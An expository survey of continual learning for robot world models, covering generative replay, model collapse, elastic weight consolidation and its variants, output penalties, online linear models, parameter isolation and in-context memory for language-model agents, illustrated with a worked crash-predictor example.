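Unlike generated data, real data can correct the old model's mistakes and show how familiar places connect. A generator can propose positions in two rooms, but an agent that never walked between them has no experience of the doorway. The method requires that the agent can return to the places it learned earlier. A robot that can leave the living room could refresh its knowledge of the kitchen by going back there, but a robot moved to a new owner's home could not.

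A separate policy, the reviewer, collects this reward and takes as many steps as the policy that works on the task. When Sun and colleagues gave both rewards to a single policy, the Cheetah's performance on its third training task fell from 624 to 331. That policy spent time in old places unrelated to its current task.

Even without generated examples, the reviewer's revisiting preserved some old predictions in the gridworld after the third and fourth tasks, though the full method preserved more. Extra exploration alone does not seem to explain the benefit, because DRAGO had a higher average than plain continued training with a general curiosity reward on all four Cheetah tests, including 332 against 134 on the switch from jumping to running backwards.

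### Do rare cases disappear first?

The main objection to generative replay is that each generator learns partly from the previous one, so errors can build up like those in a photocopy of a photocopy. Sun and colleagues concede that the generator's memory may become "blurry" as tasks accumulate. They did not see this happen, but suggest their tasks may have been too few and too simple to reveal it.

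Another weakness of DRAGO is that the loss for each new generator gives equal weight to the old generator's output and to current data. If every generator reproduced this mixture exactly, the first task's share of generated examples would halve with each new task. That share would be a quarter after three tasks, which is still plenty for four rooms, but only about 0.2% after ten. A reservoir would give each of ten equally long tasks 10%. Giving the old generator's output more weight as the number of tasks grows would fix this.

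How often a game appears in the generated data does seem to matter. When Ketz and colleagues trained a world model on six games in sequence, prediction loss tended to rise more for games that appeared less often (a rank correlation of −0.58). With more than ten games, some predictions degraded noticeably if a game was absent for too long or first appeared late in training.

Rare events can also vanish by chance. The falling glass made up 20 of the robot's first 10 million steps, or two in a million. Suppose that at every switch the next generator learns the old experiences from a million generated examples and reproduces the frequencies in that sample exactly. There is about a 14% chance that the first million examples contain no falling glass. Once the event is missing, no later generator can restore it without new real data. The chance that it has disappeared is about 54% after five switches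 and 71% after ten. Generating more examples lowers these chances, but a real generator also makes errors, which this calculation leaves out.

Researchers call the general problem model collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) distinguishes an early stage, in which a model loses rare events, from a late stage, in which its outputs have little variety left. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) explains the early stage much as the glass example does: each round starts with slightly fewer rare cases than the last. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) cites proofs that if generated data completely replaces real data in every round, variety eventually disappears, regardless of the model's capacity.

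Zverev, Koepke and Henriques (2025) ran the most direct test in *On the Dangers of Bootstrapping Generation for Continual Learning and Beyond*. They trained image generators on photographs of 102 kinds of flowers, then repeatedly retrained them on their own output. Eventually, by a standard measure of image similarity, the generated images were as different from the originals as unrelated photographs were. The labels deteriorated faster than the images. Within a few rounds, a classifier trained on the generated images and labels did little better than chance on real flowers. In a world model, the predicted next state corresponds to the label, so a generated scene could still look right after its predicted outcome has become wrong.

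This was deliberately a worst case, with no real data after the first round. *Context Collapse* reports a 2025 argument that many predictions of catastrophic collapse rest on unrealistic training setups. DRAGO adds real data in every round, but only from the current task. Real footage of the living room keeps the generator accurate about that room but doesn't help keep its examples of the kitchen accurate. The reviewer could bring back real kitchen data, but in the published algorithm only the world model trains on what the reviewer collects. Sun and colleagues mention the possibility of training the generator on it too, which would be an obvious improvement.

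Collapse can also be hard to notice. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) retrained a generator of clothing images for six rounds on a mixture of real images and its own output, some of it with added noise. A classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. A robot that checked only how many of its generated scenes were kitchens could miss a similar loss.

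### Rehearsal in video models

In *World Action Models Enable Continual Imitation Learning with Recurrent Generative Replays*, Govind, Reilly and colleagues (2026) test generative replay on much larger models. They use a world-action model, a single network that predicts both future video frames and the robot's actions, to generate its own replay data. Their method, ReGen, gives the model the written instruction for an old task and a real image from the current task. The model predicts actions and a future image, takes that image as its next input, and continues until it predicts that the task is complete. ReGen generates ten such sequences for each old task and mixes them with demonstrations of the new task.

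The team tested ReGen on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The model first learned six tasks together, then four more one at a time. The table shows what percentage of its success rate on a task the model lost, on average, after moving on to later tasks.

| Method | Object tasks | Goal tasks | Spatial tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 82.6 | 100 | 99.8 |
| EWC | 87.5 | 99.4 | 99.9 |
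| ReGen | 26.1 | 44.9 | 17.6 |
| Old policy's actions, run in the simulator | 3.0 | 15.4 | −0.02 |
| Stored real demonstrations | 4.8 | 7.2 | −0.28 |

ReGen prevented more than half of the forgetting, but stored demonstrations did much better. For its result on the spatial tasks, ReGen also used object layouts from the old tasks, because the model could not reliably generate events involving objects that were not in its starting image. On a real arm with three tasks, ReGen reduced forgetting from 96.3% to 60.5%.

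The simulator row helps explain the remaining gap. When old policies acted in the simulator, which supplied correct images and outcomes, most of the forgetting disappeared. ReGen's generated images got worse at every stage of training, and the outcomes they showed were often wrong. At the first stage, 83% of the generated sequences appeared to show success, but only 42% succeeded when the team ran their actions in the simulator. Like the game scores in the buffer experiments, these success rates don't measure the model's predictions separately.

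Later methods check the generated sequences before using them. *Data-Free Continual Learning for World Action Model with Rectified Generative Replay* describes a system that generates sequences from the written instruction alone. A separate vision-language model cuts each sequence where the task ends, because the generator tends to keep the arm moving afterwards. The system then simulates the robot performing the generated actions, compares the simulated motion with the generated video, and keeps the half of the sequences that match best. Average success over all tasks at the end of training was 12.5% with plain fine-tuning, 70.4% with unchecked sequences, 92.7% with checked ones and 94.6% with real demonstrations.

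This system also avoids repeated copying, because it generates the sequences for each task once, just after learning the task from real data, and stores them for all later training. However, storage again grows with the number of tasks. If the stored video closely resembles the owner's kitchen, deleting the original footage may do little to protect the owner's privacy.

Another option is to keep a small amount of real data. *RIFAR* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) stores the first 16 steps of 20 demonstrations for each task, about 5% of the steps in a full set of 50, and generates the rest. A second model estimates which actions would produce the generated images, and the system rejects sequences whose own actions disagree with that estimate. This check raised the share of sequences that worked in the simulator from 44.0% to 76.9%. In the team's own runs on the goal tasks, RIFAR's loss was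 7.45%, compared with 46.7% for ReGen and 4.62% with all 50 real demonstrations.

Such checks remove sequences that contradict themselves, but they can't add rare events that the generator never produces. Results with different amounts of replay suggest that generated sequences mostly show typical behaviour. With one generated sequence per old task, the system in *Data-Free Continual Learning for World Action Model with Rectified Generative Replay* reached 79.2% success on the spatial tasks, compared with 69.6% with one real demonstration per task, perhaps because a single real example can be unusual. With more examples per task, real demonstrations gave higher success because they cover more variation than generated sequences do.

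## How well do elastic weight consolidation and similar penalties protect old knowledge?

Replay buffers and generators protect what the robot learned in the kitchen by supplying more kitchen examples. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016), needs no kitchen examples after the robot leaves. The robot records how much each weight of its world model mattered in the kitchen, and later training penalizes changes to the weights that mattered most.

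### From Bayes' rule to a penalty

Training normally produces one setting of the weights. The derivation of EWC starts from a probability distribution over all possible settings. Let θ stand for the full set of weights, A for the kitchen data and B for the living-room data. Bayes' rule gives

log p(θ | A, B) = log p(B | θ) + log p(θ | A) − log p(B | A).

The left side is the posterior, the distribution over weights after both rooms. The first term on the right measures how well the weights predict the living room, and is the ordinary training loss with its sign reversed. The second term is the posterior after the kitchen alone, which now serves as the prior for the living room. The last term doesn't depend on θ, so training can ignore it. The second term contains all the information the kitchen data provides about the weights, so a robot that could store that distribution exactly could delete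 the kitchen footage without losing any of that information.

No one can store it exactly for a large network, so EWC approximates it with a Gaussian. Kitchen training ended at some weights θ*, where the posterior has a peak. The slope at a peak is zero, so close to θ* the log posterior falls away as a quadratic. Its curvature is roughly the number of kitchen examples times the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the model's predictions respond to a small change in the weights. EWC then makes two simplifications. It keeps one Fisher value per weight (the diagonal of the full Fisher matrix), and it replaces the number of examples with an adjustable strength. The loss becomes

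L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) × Σ_i F_i × (θ_i − θ*_i)².

L_B is the loss on the new data. For each weight i, θ_i is its current value, θ*_i is its value at the end of the old training, and F_i is its Fisher information. Σ_i sums over all the weights, and λ sets how important the old data is relative to the new. The penalty pulls each weight back toward its old value, more strongly where F_i is larger.

### What the diagonal leaves out

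The crash predictor shows the cost of keeping only the diagonal. It starts at weights of (1, 1), which correctly predict a noise of 2 for the falling glass, and it has to learn that a falling cushion makes no noise. Let the loss be half the squared error and λ be 1. With this loss, the Fisher matrix for one example contains the products of its inputs. The glass has input (1, 1), so all four entries of the matrix are 1, and the diagonal is (1, 1). Calling the two weights w₁ (falling) and w₂ (glass), EWC minimises

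½w₁² + ½(w₁ − 1)² + ½(w₂ − 1)².

The first term is the loss on the cushion and the other two are the penalty. The minimum is at (0.5, 1), where the predictor gives 1.5 for the glass and 0.5 for the cushion, an error of 0.5 on each fact. Changing λ only shifts error from one fact to the other, because the error on the glass is 1/(1 + λ) and the error on the cushion is λ/(1 + λ), which always add up to 1.

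With the full matrix, the penalty is ½(w₁ + w₂ − 2)², which equals the original loss on the glass. The minimum is then at (0, 2), with no error on either fact.

The prediction for the glass depends only on the sum of the two weights, so it stays the same if the first falls by 1 and the second rises by 1. The off-diagonal entries record this trade-off. Without them, the penalty holds each weight near 1 separately, and the second weight stays at 1 because the prediction for the cushion doesn't use it.

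A network with 10 million weights has 10 million diagonal entries but 100 trillion entries in the full matrix, so researchers look for something in between. Ritter, Botev and Barber (2018) approximated the matrix one layer at a time, keeping the interactions between weights in the same layer. Their network stayed above 90% accuracy over a sequence of 50 digit-recognition tasks, well ahead of related methods. A rank-1 matrix takes less memory because a single list of numbers, one per weight, can describe it. The matrix for the glass is rank-1. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, yield a rank-1 approximation without extra computation.

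### The original experiments

Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested EWC on handwritten digits. Each task shuffled the pixels of every image in its own fixed way, so the network had to learn a new solution each time. With plain training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. A penalty of equal strength on every weight reduced the forgetting but left the network too little freedom to learn the next task. With EWC, it learned many tasks in sequence with only a modest rise in error. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) published a replication under the same title, which confirmed that EWC greatly reduces forgetting on shuffled and rotated digits but slightly slows the learning of new tasks.

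In the second test, an agent played ten Atari games in random order and returned to each one several times. Each game was worth at most 1 point, for playing at human level, so the maximum total was 10. With plain training, the agent never learned to play more than one game, and its total stayed below 1. The agent with EWC learned several, though it did not match ten separate networks trained on one game each.

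That agent had a good deal of help besides the penalty. It kept a separate replay buffer for each game it recognised, reserved some weights in each layer for each game, and used a network with about four times as many weights as the standard one. It also learned a policy without a world model, so the result is only weak evidence of how well the penalty protects a world model's predictions.

Another experiment exposed a weakness in the importance estimates. The team trained a network on a single game and then added random noise to its weights. Noise concentrated on the weights with low Fisher values did less damage than noise spread evenly, as it should if those values measure importance. But noise confined to changes that should have had no effect, according to the Fisher estimate, did just as much damage as the low-Fisher noise. The method was therefore too confident that some weights didn't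 matter, and Kirkpatrick and colleagues thought this was probably its main limitation.

### How should penalties add up over several tasks?

For a third task, Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed one penalty anchored at the weights from the first task and another at the weights from the second. Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, objected that this counts the first task twice. The weights from the second task already reflect the first, because they were trained under the first penalty. Applying Bayes' rule repeatedly gives a single penalty, anchored at the most recent weights, whose strength is the sum of all the Fisher values so far.

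The two methods give different results if the robot spends a second period training its crash predictor on cushions. After the first period, diagonal EWC left the weight for falling at 0.5. With Huszár's single penalty, the weight then drops to 1/3, which is the right compromise, under the diagonal approximation, for one lot of glass and two of cushions. With separate penalties it stays at 0.5, because one penalty still pulls it towards 1 and the other holds it at 0.5.

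Huszár objected to the method's justification more than to its results. In his published letter, *Note on the quadratic penalties in elastic weight consolidation* (2018), he called the method remarkably effective and pointed out that giving later tasks a larger λ could hide the bias. Kirkpatrick and colleagues defended the original penalty as empirically valid in their *Reply to Huszár* (2018). After the reply appeared, a referee for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, described the comparison between the two approaches as "still in debate".

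Online EWC, a later variant, also keeps one running total of Fisher values, and shrinks the old total by a fixed factor at each update. It has done better than the original in more recent tests, but those tests don't settle who was right about double counting, because the shrinking could also explain the improvement.

### Measuring importance during training

EWC measures importance once, at the end of a task. Synaptic intelligence, which Zenke and colleagues proposed in 2017, measures it throughout training. At each step, it estimates how much a weight's change lowered the loss by multiplying that change by the slope of the loss with respect to the weight and reversing the sign. As *Continual Learning in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) describes, the method then adds up these estimates over the task, sets any negative total to zero, and uses the totals to compute the importance values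 for the penalty. The final step is usually to divide each total by the sum of the square of the weight's overall movement and a small constant that prevents division by zero.

Tracking each weight's contribution takes little computation and uses only information local to that weight. *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning* (2024) notes that under plain gradient descent, a weight can estimate its contribution by summing the squares of its own updates. This makes the method more plausible than EWC as a model of biological synapses.

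Suppose the crash predictor had learned about the glass in small steps, starting from weights of (0, 0). The loss falls from 2 to 0. Each weight accounts for half of that drop and moves by 1, so both get an importance of 1. Synaptic intelligence therefore misses the trade-off between them, just as the diagonal Fisher does. Unlike the diagonal Fisher, it also gives an importance of 0 to any weight that already has the right value and never moves, however much the prediction depends on it. This could apply to much of the network in a world model that is well trained before deployment and then keeps learning.

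### When good predictions get too little protection

The original EWC paper does not explain how to compute the Fisher information. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (2025) notes that later papers rarely explain it either, and that existing implementations differ. Whether EWC works can depend on how the Fisher information is computed.

The proper calculation averages squared gradients over all the outcomes to which the model assigns some probability. A common shortcut uses only the outcome that occurred. With weights of (1, 1), the crash predictor's error on the recorded glass is 0, so the gradient is 0, and the shortcut gives both weights an importance of 0. Training on the cushion then ends at (0, 1), as it would without the penalty.

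Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, found this problem in image classifiers. The more confidently and correctly a network classifies an image, the smaller its gradients, and the less EWC protects the weights responsible. A larger λ can compensate if all the importance values are too small by the same factor, but it can't fix the ranking of the weights. Their remedy, EWC-DR, reverses the sign of the network's raw class scores when computing importance. A confident correct answer is then treated as a large error, so the weights behind it get high importance values.

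Five penalties were compared on image datasets with 100 classes. The classes arrived in groups, and the network kept no old images. The table gives the network's final accuracy, in percent, on test images from all 100 classes. Memory Aware Synapses, another variant of EWC, measures how much the size of the network's output changes when a weight changes.

| Method | CIFAR-100, ten groups of 10 | ImageNet-Subset, ten groups of 10 | ImageNet-Subset, 50 classes, then ten groups of 5 |
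|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 10.6 | 10.6 | 5.8 |
| Online EWC | 17.5 | 12.8 | 16.1 |
| Synaptic intelligence | 9.9 | 9.1 | 4.8 |
| Memory Aware Synapses | 23.4 | 24.4 | 13.7 |
| EWC-DR | 29.4 | 35.0 | 58.9 |

A network that classified the last group perfectly and had forgotten everything else would score 10, 10 and 5. EWC and synaptic intelligence score close to that in every column, so they may have preserved almost nothing. The test is hard because the network has to pick from all the classes without being told which group an image belongs to. A world model has no growing list of classes to choose from, so it might do better.

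Liu and Chang also trained a transformer (the type of network behind language models) on four tasks that combine images and text. The table shows accuracy on each of the first three tasks, right after training on that task and again after training on the fourth.

| Task | EWC: just after → at the end | EWC-DR: just after → at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about images | 67.9 → 18.7 | 67.7 → 33.6 |
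| Judging statements about pairs of photographs | 72.9 → 52.1 | 72.8 → 66.5 |
| Judging whether an image supports a statement | 74.6 → 41.8 | 74.6 → 50.9 |

Both methods reached about 59% accuracy on the fourth task, so EWC-DR's better memory did not impair new learning. EWC-DR still lost half of its accuracy on the first task.

EWC has done no better in models that predict the future. In the DRAGO experiments, it had a higher average score than plain continued training on only four of the eight test tasks. The world-action model that Govind and colleagues trained forgot about as much with EWC as with plain fine-tuning. Vanishing gradients might explain part of this, though no one seems to have checked. EWC-DR would need adapting for many world models, because a network that predicts pixel values directly has no class scores to reverse.

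### Penalising changed predictions instead of changed weights

We want the robot to keep its predictions about the kitchen, and its weights matter only because they produce those predictions. Swaroop's PhD thesis makes this argument for penalising changes in a network's outputs directly. To do this, the trainer keeps a frozen copy of the old model and penalises the new model whenever its output differs from the copy's.

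The difference between the two models' predictions is often measured as a KL divergence. If both models predict a noise level with Gaussian uncertainty of variance 1, the KL divergence is half the squared difference between the predicted levels. For small changes in the weights, the average KL divergence on the old data is approximately half the squared change in the weights, weighted by the full Fisher matrix. EWC therefore roughly approximates an output penalty on the old data for small changes, but leaves out the interactions between weights.

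The result depends heavily on which inputs the robot uses to compare the two models. If it uses a stored falling glass, the penalty is ½(w₁ + w₂ − 2)², the same as with the full Fisher matrix, and the crash predictor reaches (0, 2) with no errors. If it has only inputs from the living room and uses the falling cushion, the penalty is ½(w₁ − 1)², because the old model wrongly predicts 1 for the cushion. Training then ends at (0.5, 1), so the robot keeps half of its old error on the cushion and still loses part of what it knew about glass.

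Learning without forgetting, a well-known method from image classification, takes the second approach and compares the old and new models on new inputs. *Sustainable Federated Continual Learning for environmental monitoring*, a review, describes how the method uses the old model's graded outputs as training targets without storing any raw data. In its original setting, the old and new tasks had separate outputs, so the old targets did not directly contradict the new labels. They can conflict in a world model, which usually has a single output for the next state. Swaroop's method, FROMP, compares outputs on a few memorable past examples, so it again needs a small replay buffer. DRAGO applies an output penalty to generated inputs, which carries the risks of using generated data.

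Developers of language models use a KL penalty routinely. When they train a model on reward, they typically maximise

average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ reference model),

where the reference is a frozen earlier version and β sets the strength. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, measured what happens as this divergence grows. They trained models of 3 to 32 billion weights to behave safely and then fine-tuned them on school mathematics, without a penalty. Scores for both safety and helpfulness fell as the models moved away from their starting points, though larger models lost less. At a divergence of about 0.3 per token (a token is a word or part of a word), helpfulness dropped consistently in all of them.

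The new model can lose some old predictions even when the average divergence is small. If falling glasses make up two in a million of the inputs, the new model can be badly wrong about all of them with almost no effect on the average. If the comparison uses only living-room inputs, the average doesn't measure changes in the model's predictions about the kitchen.

Sabbaghi and colleagues also tried to prepare a model before the later training starts. Their method rewards the model for solutions that would still score well after any change within a set KL divergence. After later fine-tuning on code, mathematics models trained this way had 22% higher accuracy on a standard mathematics test than models with ordinary reward training. This could help when whoever does the later training applies no penalty. For a world model, the equivalent would be to train for low prediction error across a neighbourhood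 of similar models.

### Difficulties for a world model in use

EWC requires task boundaries, because it measures importance and sets the anchor when a task ends. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026), which adds EWC to an agent's policy, assumes the boundaries are known. The Atari agent inferred from the pixels which game it was playing, and giving it the game's identity improved its score only modestly. But Atari games look very different from each other. When a household robot carries a glass from the kitchen into the living room, or sees the same kitchen under different light, it isn't obvious where one task ends.

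The robot could update its penalty on a timer instead, say every night. Suppose it trains on cushions every day in the living room, until the weights settle. With the diagonal Fisher and Huszár's single penalty, the weight for falling is 1/2 after the first day, 1/3 after the second and 1/10 after the ninth. By then the predicted noise of the glass has dropped to 1.1, close to the 1 it would reach with no protection. With separate penalties, the weight stays at 1/2, so the prediction for the glass gets no worse, but the robot never finishes learning about the cushion. The full Fisher matrix avoids both problems, since the weights reach (0, 2) on the first day and stay there.

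Stiffness can also build up in weights that the robot needs for new learning. Each night adds to a weight's total importance, and after 100 equal additions, a new day's data moves the weight only about 1% of the way to the value that best fits that data. Online EWC prevents this by shrinking the old total each night. With a shrinking factor of 0.9, the total never exceeds ten times one night's contribution. However, the kitchen's contribution falls to 12% of its original size after 20 nights, so the robot stays flexible but gradually loses its protection of what it learned about the kitchen.

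Sawada and Tani (2026), in *Free-Energy-Gated Plasticity for Real-Time Online Motor Learning in Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, avoid using boundaries. Their robot starts with random weights and learns three repeated movements while a person guides it by hand, with no stored data and no signal that the movement has changed. The network learns quickly while its predictions are poor and almost stops learning when they are good. In controlled experiments with ten teaching sequences and five starting networks for each, this preserved old movements much better than a constant learning rate equal to its average. Applying the same learning rates in a scrambled order didn't help, so the timing mattered. The method prevents needless changes, such as those caused by small errors in a movement the robot already knows. It helps less with the cushion, where the error is large and the network has to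 change.

Importance values also depend entirely on the data used to compute them. If the Fisher information is averaged over all the robot's steps, a weight that matters only for falling glasses (two steps in a million) gets about two millionths of the importance it would get if it mattered as much at every step. EWC then lets the weight change almost freely. For a pretrained world model, the robot's operators may not be able to compute this average if the developer hasn't released the pretraining data.

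A world model's internal codes can also change. Even if a penalty kept the weights of DreamerV3's dynamics predictor fixed, a change in the encoder would give the predictor codes it was not trained on. The penalty's importance values are also based on the old codes and may no longer fit the new ones.

In *Benchmarking World Models for Continual Learning on Compositional Tasks*, Zhou, Watson and colleagues (2026) tested EWC and other methods on two world models, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2. A simulated robot arm learned simple tasks, such as picking up a cube and placing it, and then a task that combined them. EWC penalized changes to the encoder and dynamics, which all the tasks share, while each task got its own new parts for predicting reward and choosing actions. None of the methods fully succeeded at both reusing old knowledge and retaining it.

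The team noted the problem of moving codes in a third world model, PWM, which combines the outputs of several dynamics networks called experts. For each new task, PWM added experts and froze the old ones, but its single encoder kept changing, so the codes that the frozen experts received drifted. To prevent this drift, the team also ran tests with an encoder that they trained in advance and then froze. They trained it on demonstrations of every task in the benchmark, including those the agent had not yet encountered. A robot's developer could train an encoder on a broad collection of household video and freeze it before delivery, but the video might not cover everything the robot later needed to tell apart.

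## Can an agent store new experience without overwriting old weights?

Replay and penalties only limit the damage when an agent trains on the living room, because training still changes the weights that encode the kitchen. Other agents avoid the conflict. One recalculates the weights that best fit all its past data. Some give each new task its own weights, and others leave the weights unchanged and store new experience in a separate memory.

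### Solving for all past data at once

Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models*, built an agent that discards its old records but can still calculate the weights that fit them best. This is possible for any model whose prediction is a weighted sum of features, as in the crash predictor. For such a model, two running sums contain everything the past data implies about the best weights:

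A = Σ φφᵀ and B = Σ φy.

Here φ is the list of features for one example, y is the target, and Σ sums over all examples so far. A records which features occur together, and B records how each feature relates to the target. After one falling glass and one falling cushion, A has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and B is (2, 2). Solving A × w = B for the weights w gives (0, 2), which fits both examples. A hundred more cushions would change A but not the solution. In this example A is the full Fisher matrix, so it keeps the interactions between weights that diagonal EWC leaves out. A and B take up the same space however long the robot runs.

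The agent first expands its input, because a weighted sum of raw sensor readings would be too simple to predict a robot's world. The input has 26 numbers describing the arm and the objects and four describing the action. A fixed random matrix mixes these 30 numbers, and a sigmoid maps each result to a value between 0 and 1. The agent then marks where each value falls on a grid. With nine evenly spaced grid points, a value of 0.4 lies a fifth of the way from the fourth point to the fifth, so those two points get 0.8 and 0.2 and the rest get 0. The experiments used 300 two-dimensional grids, giving about 24,300 features, at most 1,200 of them active at once. The features stay fixed, and the agent learns only the weights that turn them into a predicted change of state.

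Solving for every weight at every step would be slow. The agent therefore solves only for the weights of the features that are active in the latest input, and holds the others fixed:

W_s = (A_ss + I/λ)⁻¹ × (B_s − A_sr × W_r).

The subscript s marks the active features and r marks the rest. A_ss is the part of A that links active features to each other, and A_sr is the part that links them to the rest. I is the identity matrix, and 1/λ is the strength of a small penalty on large weights. The update needs this penalty early on, when there is too little data to determine the weights.

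This shortcut weakens the protection against forgetting. Suppose the crash predictor has weights of (1, 1) after the glass and then sees only cushions. The feature for glass is inactive, so its weight stays at 1. If we ignore the small penalty, the weight for falling shrinks exactly as it did with diagonal EWC and Huszár's single penalty, and after nine cushions the predicted noise of a falling glass is only 1.1. When another glass falls, both features are active, and because the sums still contain the first glass, a single update sets the weights to (0, 2). The robot would mispredict one crash and then recover completely. The world model is strictly immune to forgetting by construction, as Liu and colleagues claim, only if the agent solves for all the weights.

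They also prove a bound on regret, which is the model's total prediction loss over T steps minus the loss of the best fixed weights in hindsight. The bound grows in proportion to √(K² × D × log T), where D is the number of features and K is the number active at once. Going from a million steps to a billion raises the bound by about a fifth, so the average regret per step shrinks towards zero. But a model can forget and still have low regret. In the cushion example, the prediction for the glass gets worse while regret stays small, because no glass falls and the error therefore adds no loss.

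The proof makes three assumptions. The targets and weights must stay within fixed limits. Enough features must be active at each step, especially if they are strongly linked to inactive ones, as "falling" is to "glass". Every new input must resemble the average past input, and the allowed difference after t steps is proportional to 1/t. Liu and colleagues describe these conditions as mild, but a robot that enters a new room would break the last one. We can therefore learn little from the theorem about the sudden changes of task that cause most forgetting, and the experiments are better evidence.

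### Six tasks on one table

The team tested the agent on Continual Bench, a simulated table where a robot arm learns to place a block, press a button, open a door, unplug a peg, close a window and close a tap. An earlier benchmark, Continual World, used the same observation slots in every task for the position of that task's object. A door handle moves in an arc and a drawer handle in a straight line, so the same observation and action could have two different outcomes, and no single world model could predict both. Continual Bench gives each object its own slots, and all six tasks share the same physics and differ only in their reward.

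The agents learned the tasks one after another, with consecutive tasks far apart on the table. They had 600 episodes in total, each up to 500 steps long. The model-based agents had no learned policy. Each used a planner that tried 150 sequences of 15 actions in the world model, kept the best tenth, and generated new sequences similar to those. After three rounds, the agent carried out the first action of the best plan and then planned again. Because these agents had no policy that could forget, a falling score is better evidence about the world model than it was for Dreamer.

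The table gives averages over seven seeds. Final success is measured on all six tasks at the end of training. The shortfall is how far success on the current task was below 100%, averaged over training, so lower is better.

| World model | Final average success | Shortfall while learning |
|---|---|---|
| Deep network, plain fine-tuning | 24.86% | 37.74% |
| Deep network, synaptic intelligence | 39.96% | 33.57% |
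| Deep network, small replay store | 61.83% | 30.83% |
| Deep network, all data kept | 73.09% | 30.95% |
| Online agent | 72.93% | 27.62% |

The online agent did as well as a deep network that kept all its data and retrained on it repeatedly. Both stopped at about 73%, so forgetting probably doesn't explain the remaining failures. The replay store held a random sample of 10,000 records and protected less against forgetting as the share of old records fell. Synaptic intelligence, the penalty that tracks each weight's importance during training, helped much less.

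The team also measured prediction error directly, on separate data from each task. After an agent moved on to another task, the error on the old one rose for every deep network except the one that kept all its data. The online agent's error stayed nearly flat. The online agent's smaller shortfall is harder to interpret, because it updated its model at every step and the deep networks updated only every 250 steps.

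These results may not extend to images. Continual Bench gives the agent the position of every handle, whereas a 64-by-64 colour image is 12,288 numbers, none of which identifies a glass by itself. A deep network can learn a feature that responds to a glass anywhere in the picture. With fixed random features, the model might have to learn about a glass on the left and a glass on the right almost separately. Adding features takes much more memory, because A has an entry for every pair of them. That is about 590 million entries for 24,300 features and 59 billion for ten times as many. Language poses a similar problem, because two sentences can state the same fact in completely different words.

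A pretrained encoder could supply better features, but it would have to stay frozen, because the sums for the old data were computed from the old features. Liu and colleagues reject this option for agents that learn as they go, because nobody can pretrain an encoder on tasks the agent hasn't met yet. They acknowledge that their model handles only inputs of moderate size and doesn't represent uncertainty.

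### Giving new knowledge its own weights

A deep network can learn its own features and keep old knowledge if each task trains different weights. PackNet, which Mallya and Lazebnik introduced in 2018, does this within a single network. After training on a task, it removes the weights with the smallest magnitudes, then retrains the remaining ones and freezes them. It trains the freed weights on the next task, which can also use the frozen weights without changing them.

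The network eventually runs out of free weights. If each task keeps half of the weights that are still free, the first task gets 50% of the network, the fifth about 3% and the tenth about 0.1%. Equal shares would avoid this decline, but setting them requires knowing the number of tasks in advance.

Liu and colleagues tested PackNet on an agent without a world model. With PackNet, the agent's final average success was 41.72%, compared with 0.69% for plain fine-tuning, 31.45% for EWC and 41.51% when the agent kept all its data. PackNet protected old skills about as well as keeping all the data did, but it did not help the agent learn. Its shortfall while learning was 78.50%, compared with 67.68% for plain fine-tuning and between 77% and 78% for the other methods.

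A hypernetwork, which is a network that outputs the weights of another network, needs less new storage for each task. Huang and colleagues used one for world models in 2021, giving each task a short code that the hypernetwork turns into a full set of weights. Because all the tasks share the hypernetwork, training on a new task can change its output for old codes, so training needs an added penalty to prevent this. Their system also kept a separate buffer for each task.

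The usual choice for a large pretrained network is to freeze it and add an adapter, a small set of extra weights. A low-rank adapter changes a large weight matrix by adding the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, an adapter of rank 32 has 262,144 weights, or 1.6% as many as the matrix itself. Storing a separate adapter of this size for each of 64 tasks would double the storage.

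Choosing which weights to use is harder. Suppose the robot freezes its kitchen weights for the crash predictor, (1, 1), and trains a copy in the living room, which ends at (0, 1). Later training cannot damage the kitchen weights. But the living-room weights predict a noise of 1 instead of 2 when a glass falls in the living room, and the kitchen weights predict 1 instead of 0 when a cushion falls in the kitchen. The robot never finds (0, 2), because isolation also stops new experience from correcting old weights.

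Many experiments tell the agent which task it is on, so it doesn't have to choose which set of weights to use. A robot could instead use whichever set has predicted best over the last few minutes. That would work for events that happen all the time, but if no glass has fallen in those minutes, the robot can't tell which set is right about a falling glass.

### Keeping experience outside the weights

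Many agents built on large language models don't change their weights after deployment. They save experience as text, and the model reads some of it before acting. The text a model can read at one time, called its context, is limited in length. An external memory holds more text, and the agent retrieves parts of it into the context. Most of these agents have no separate world model, because the language model itself predicts what an action will do. Researchers usually measure the agents' success on tasks rather than the accuracy of those predictions.

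In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) compared keeping experience in context with changing the weights. An agent with 9 billion weights worked through 109 tasks in four environments, with five different task orders in each. It made 16 attempts at every new task, and the team scored them before the agent could learn from them.

The context held transcripts of earlier attempts, up to about 76,000 tokens. In the best version, the agent kept one successful attempt per task and stopped adding them once the context was full. The weight updates used GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that makes attempts with above-average reward more likely. The updates changed a single low-rank adapter, which kept training across tasks, so this was not parameter isolation. The table shows success rates in percent.

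| Environment | No adaptation | Weight updates only | Context only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing a code library | 13.4 | 21.8 | 33.4 | 37.6 |
| Managing files through apps | 57.7 | 61.3 | 78.2 | 74.5 |
| Measuring in a simulated laboratory | 15.6 | 31.8 | 53.2 | 58.1 |
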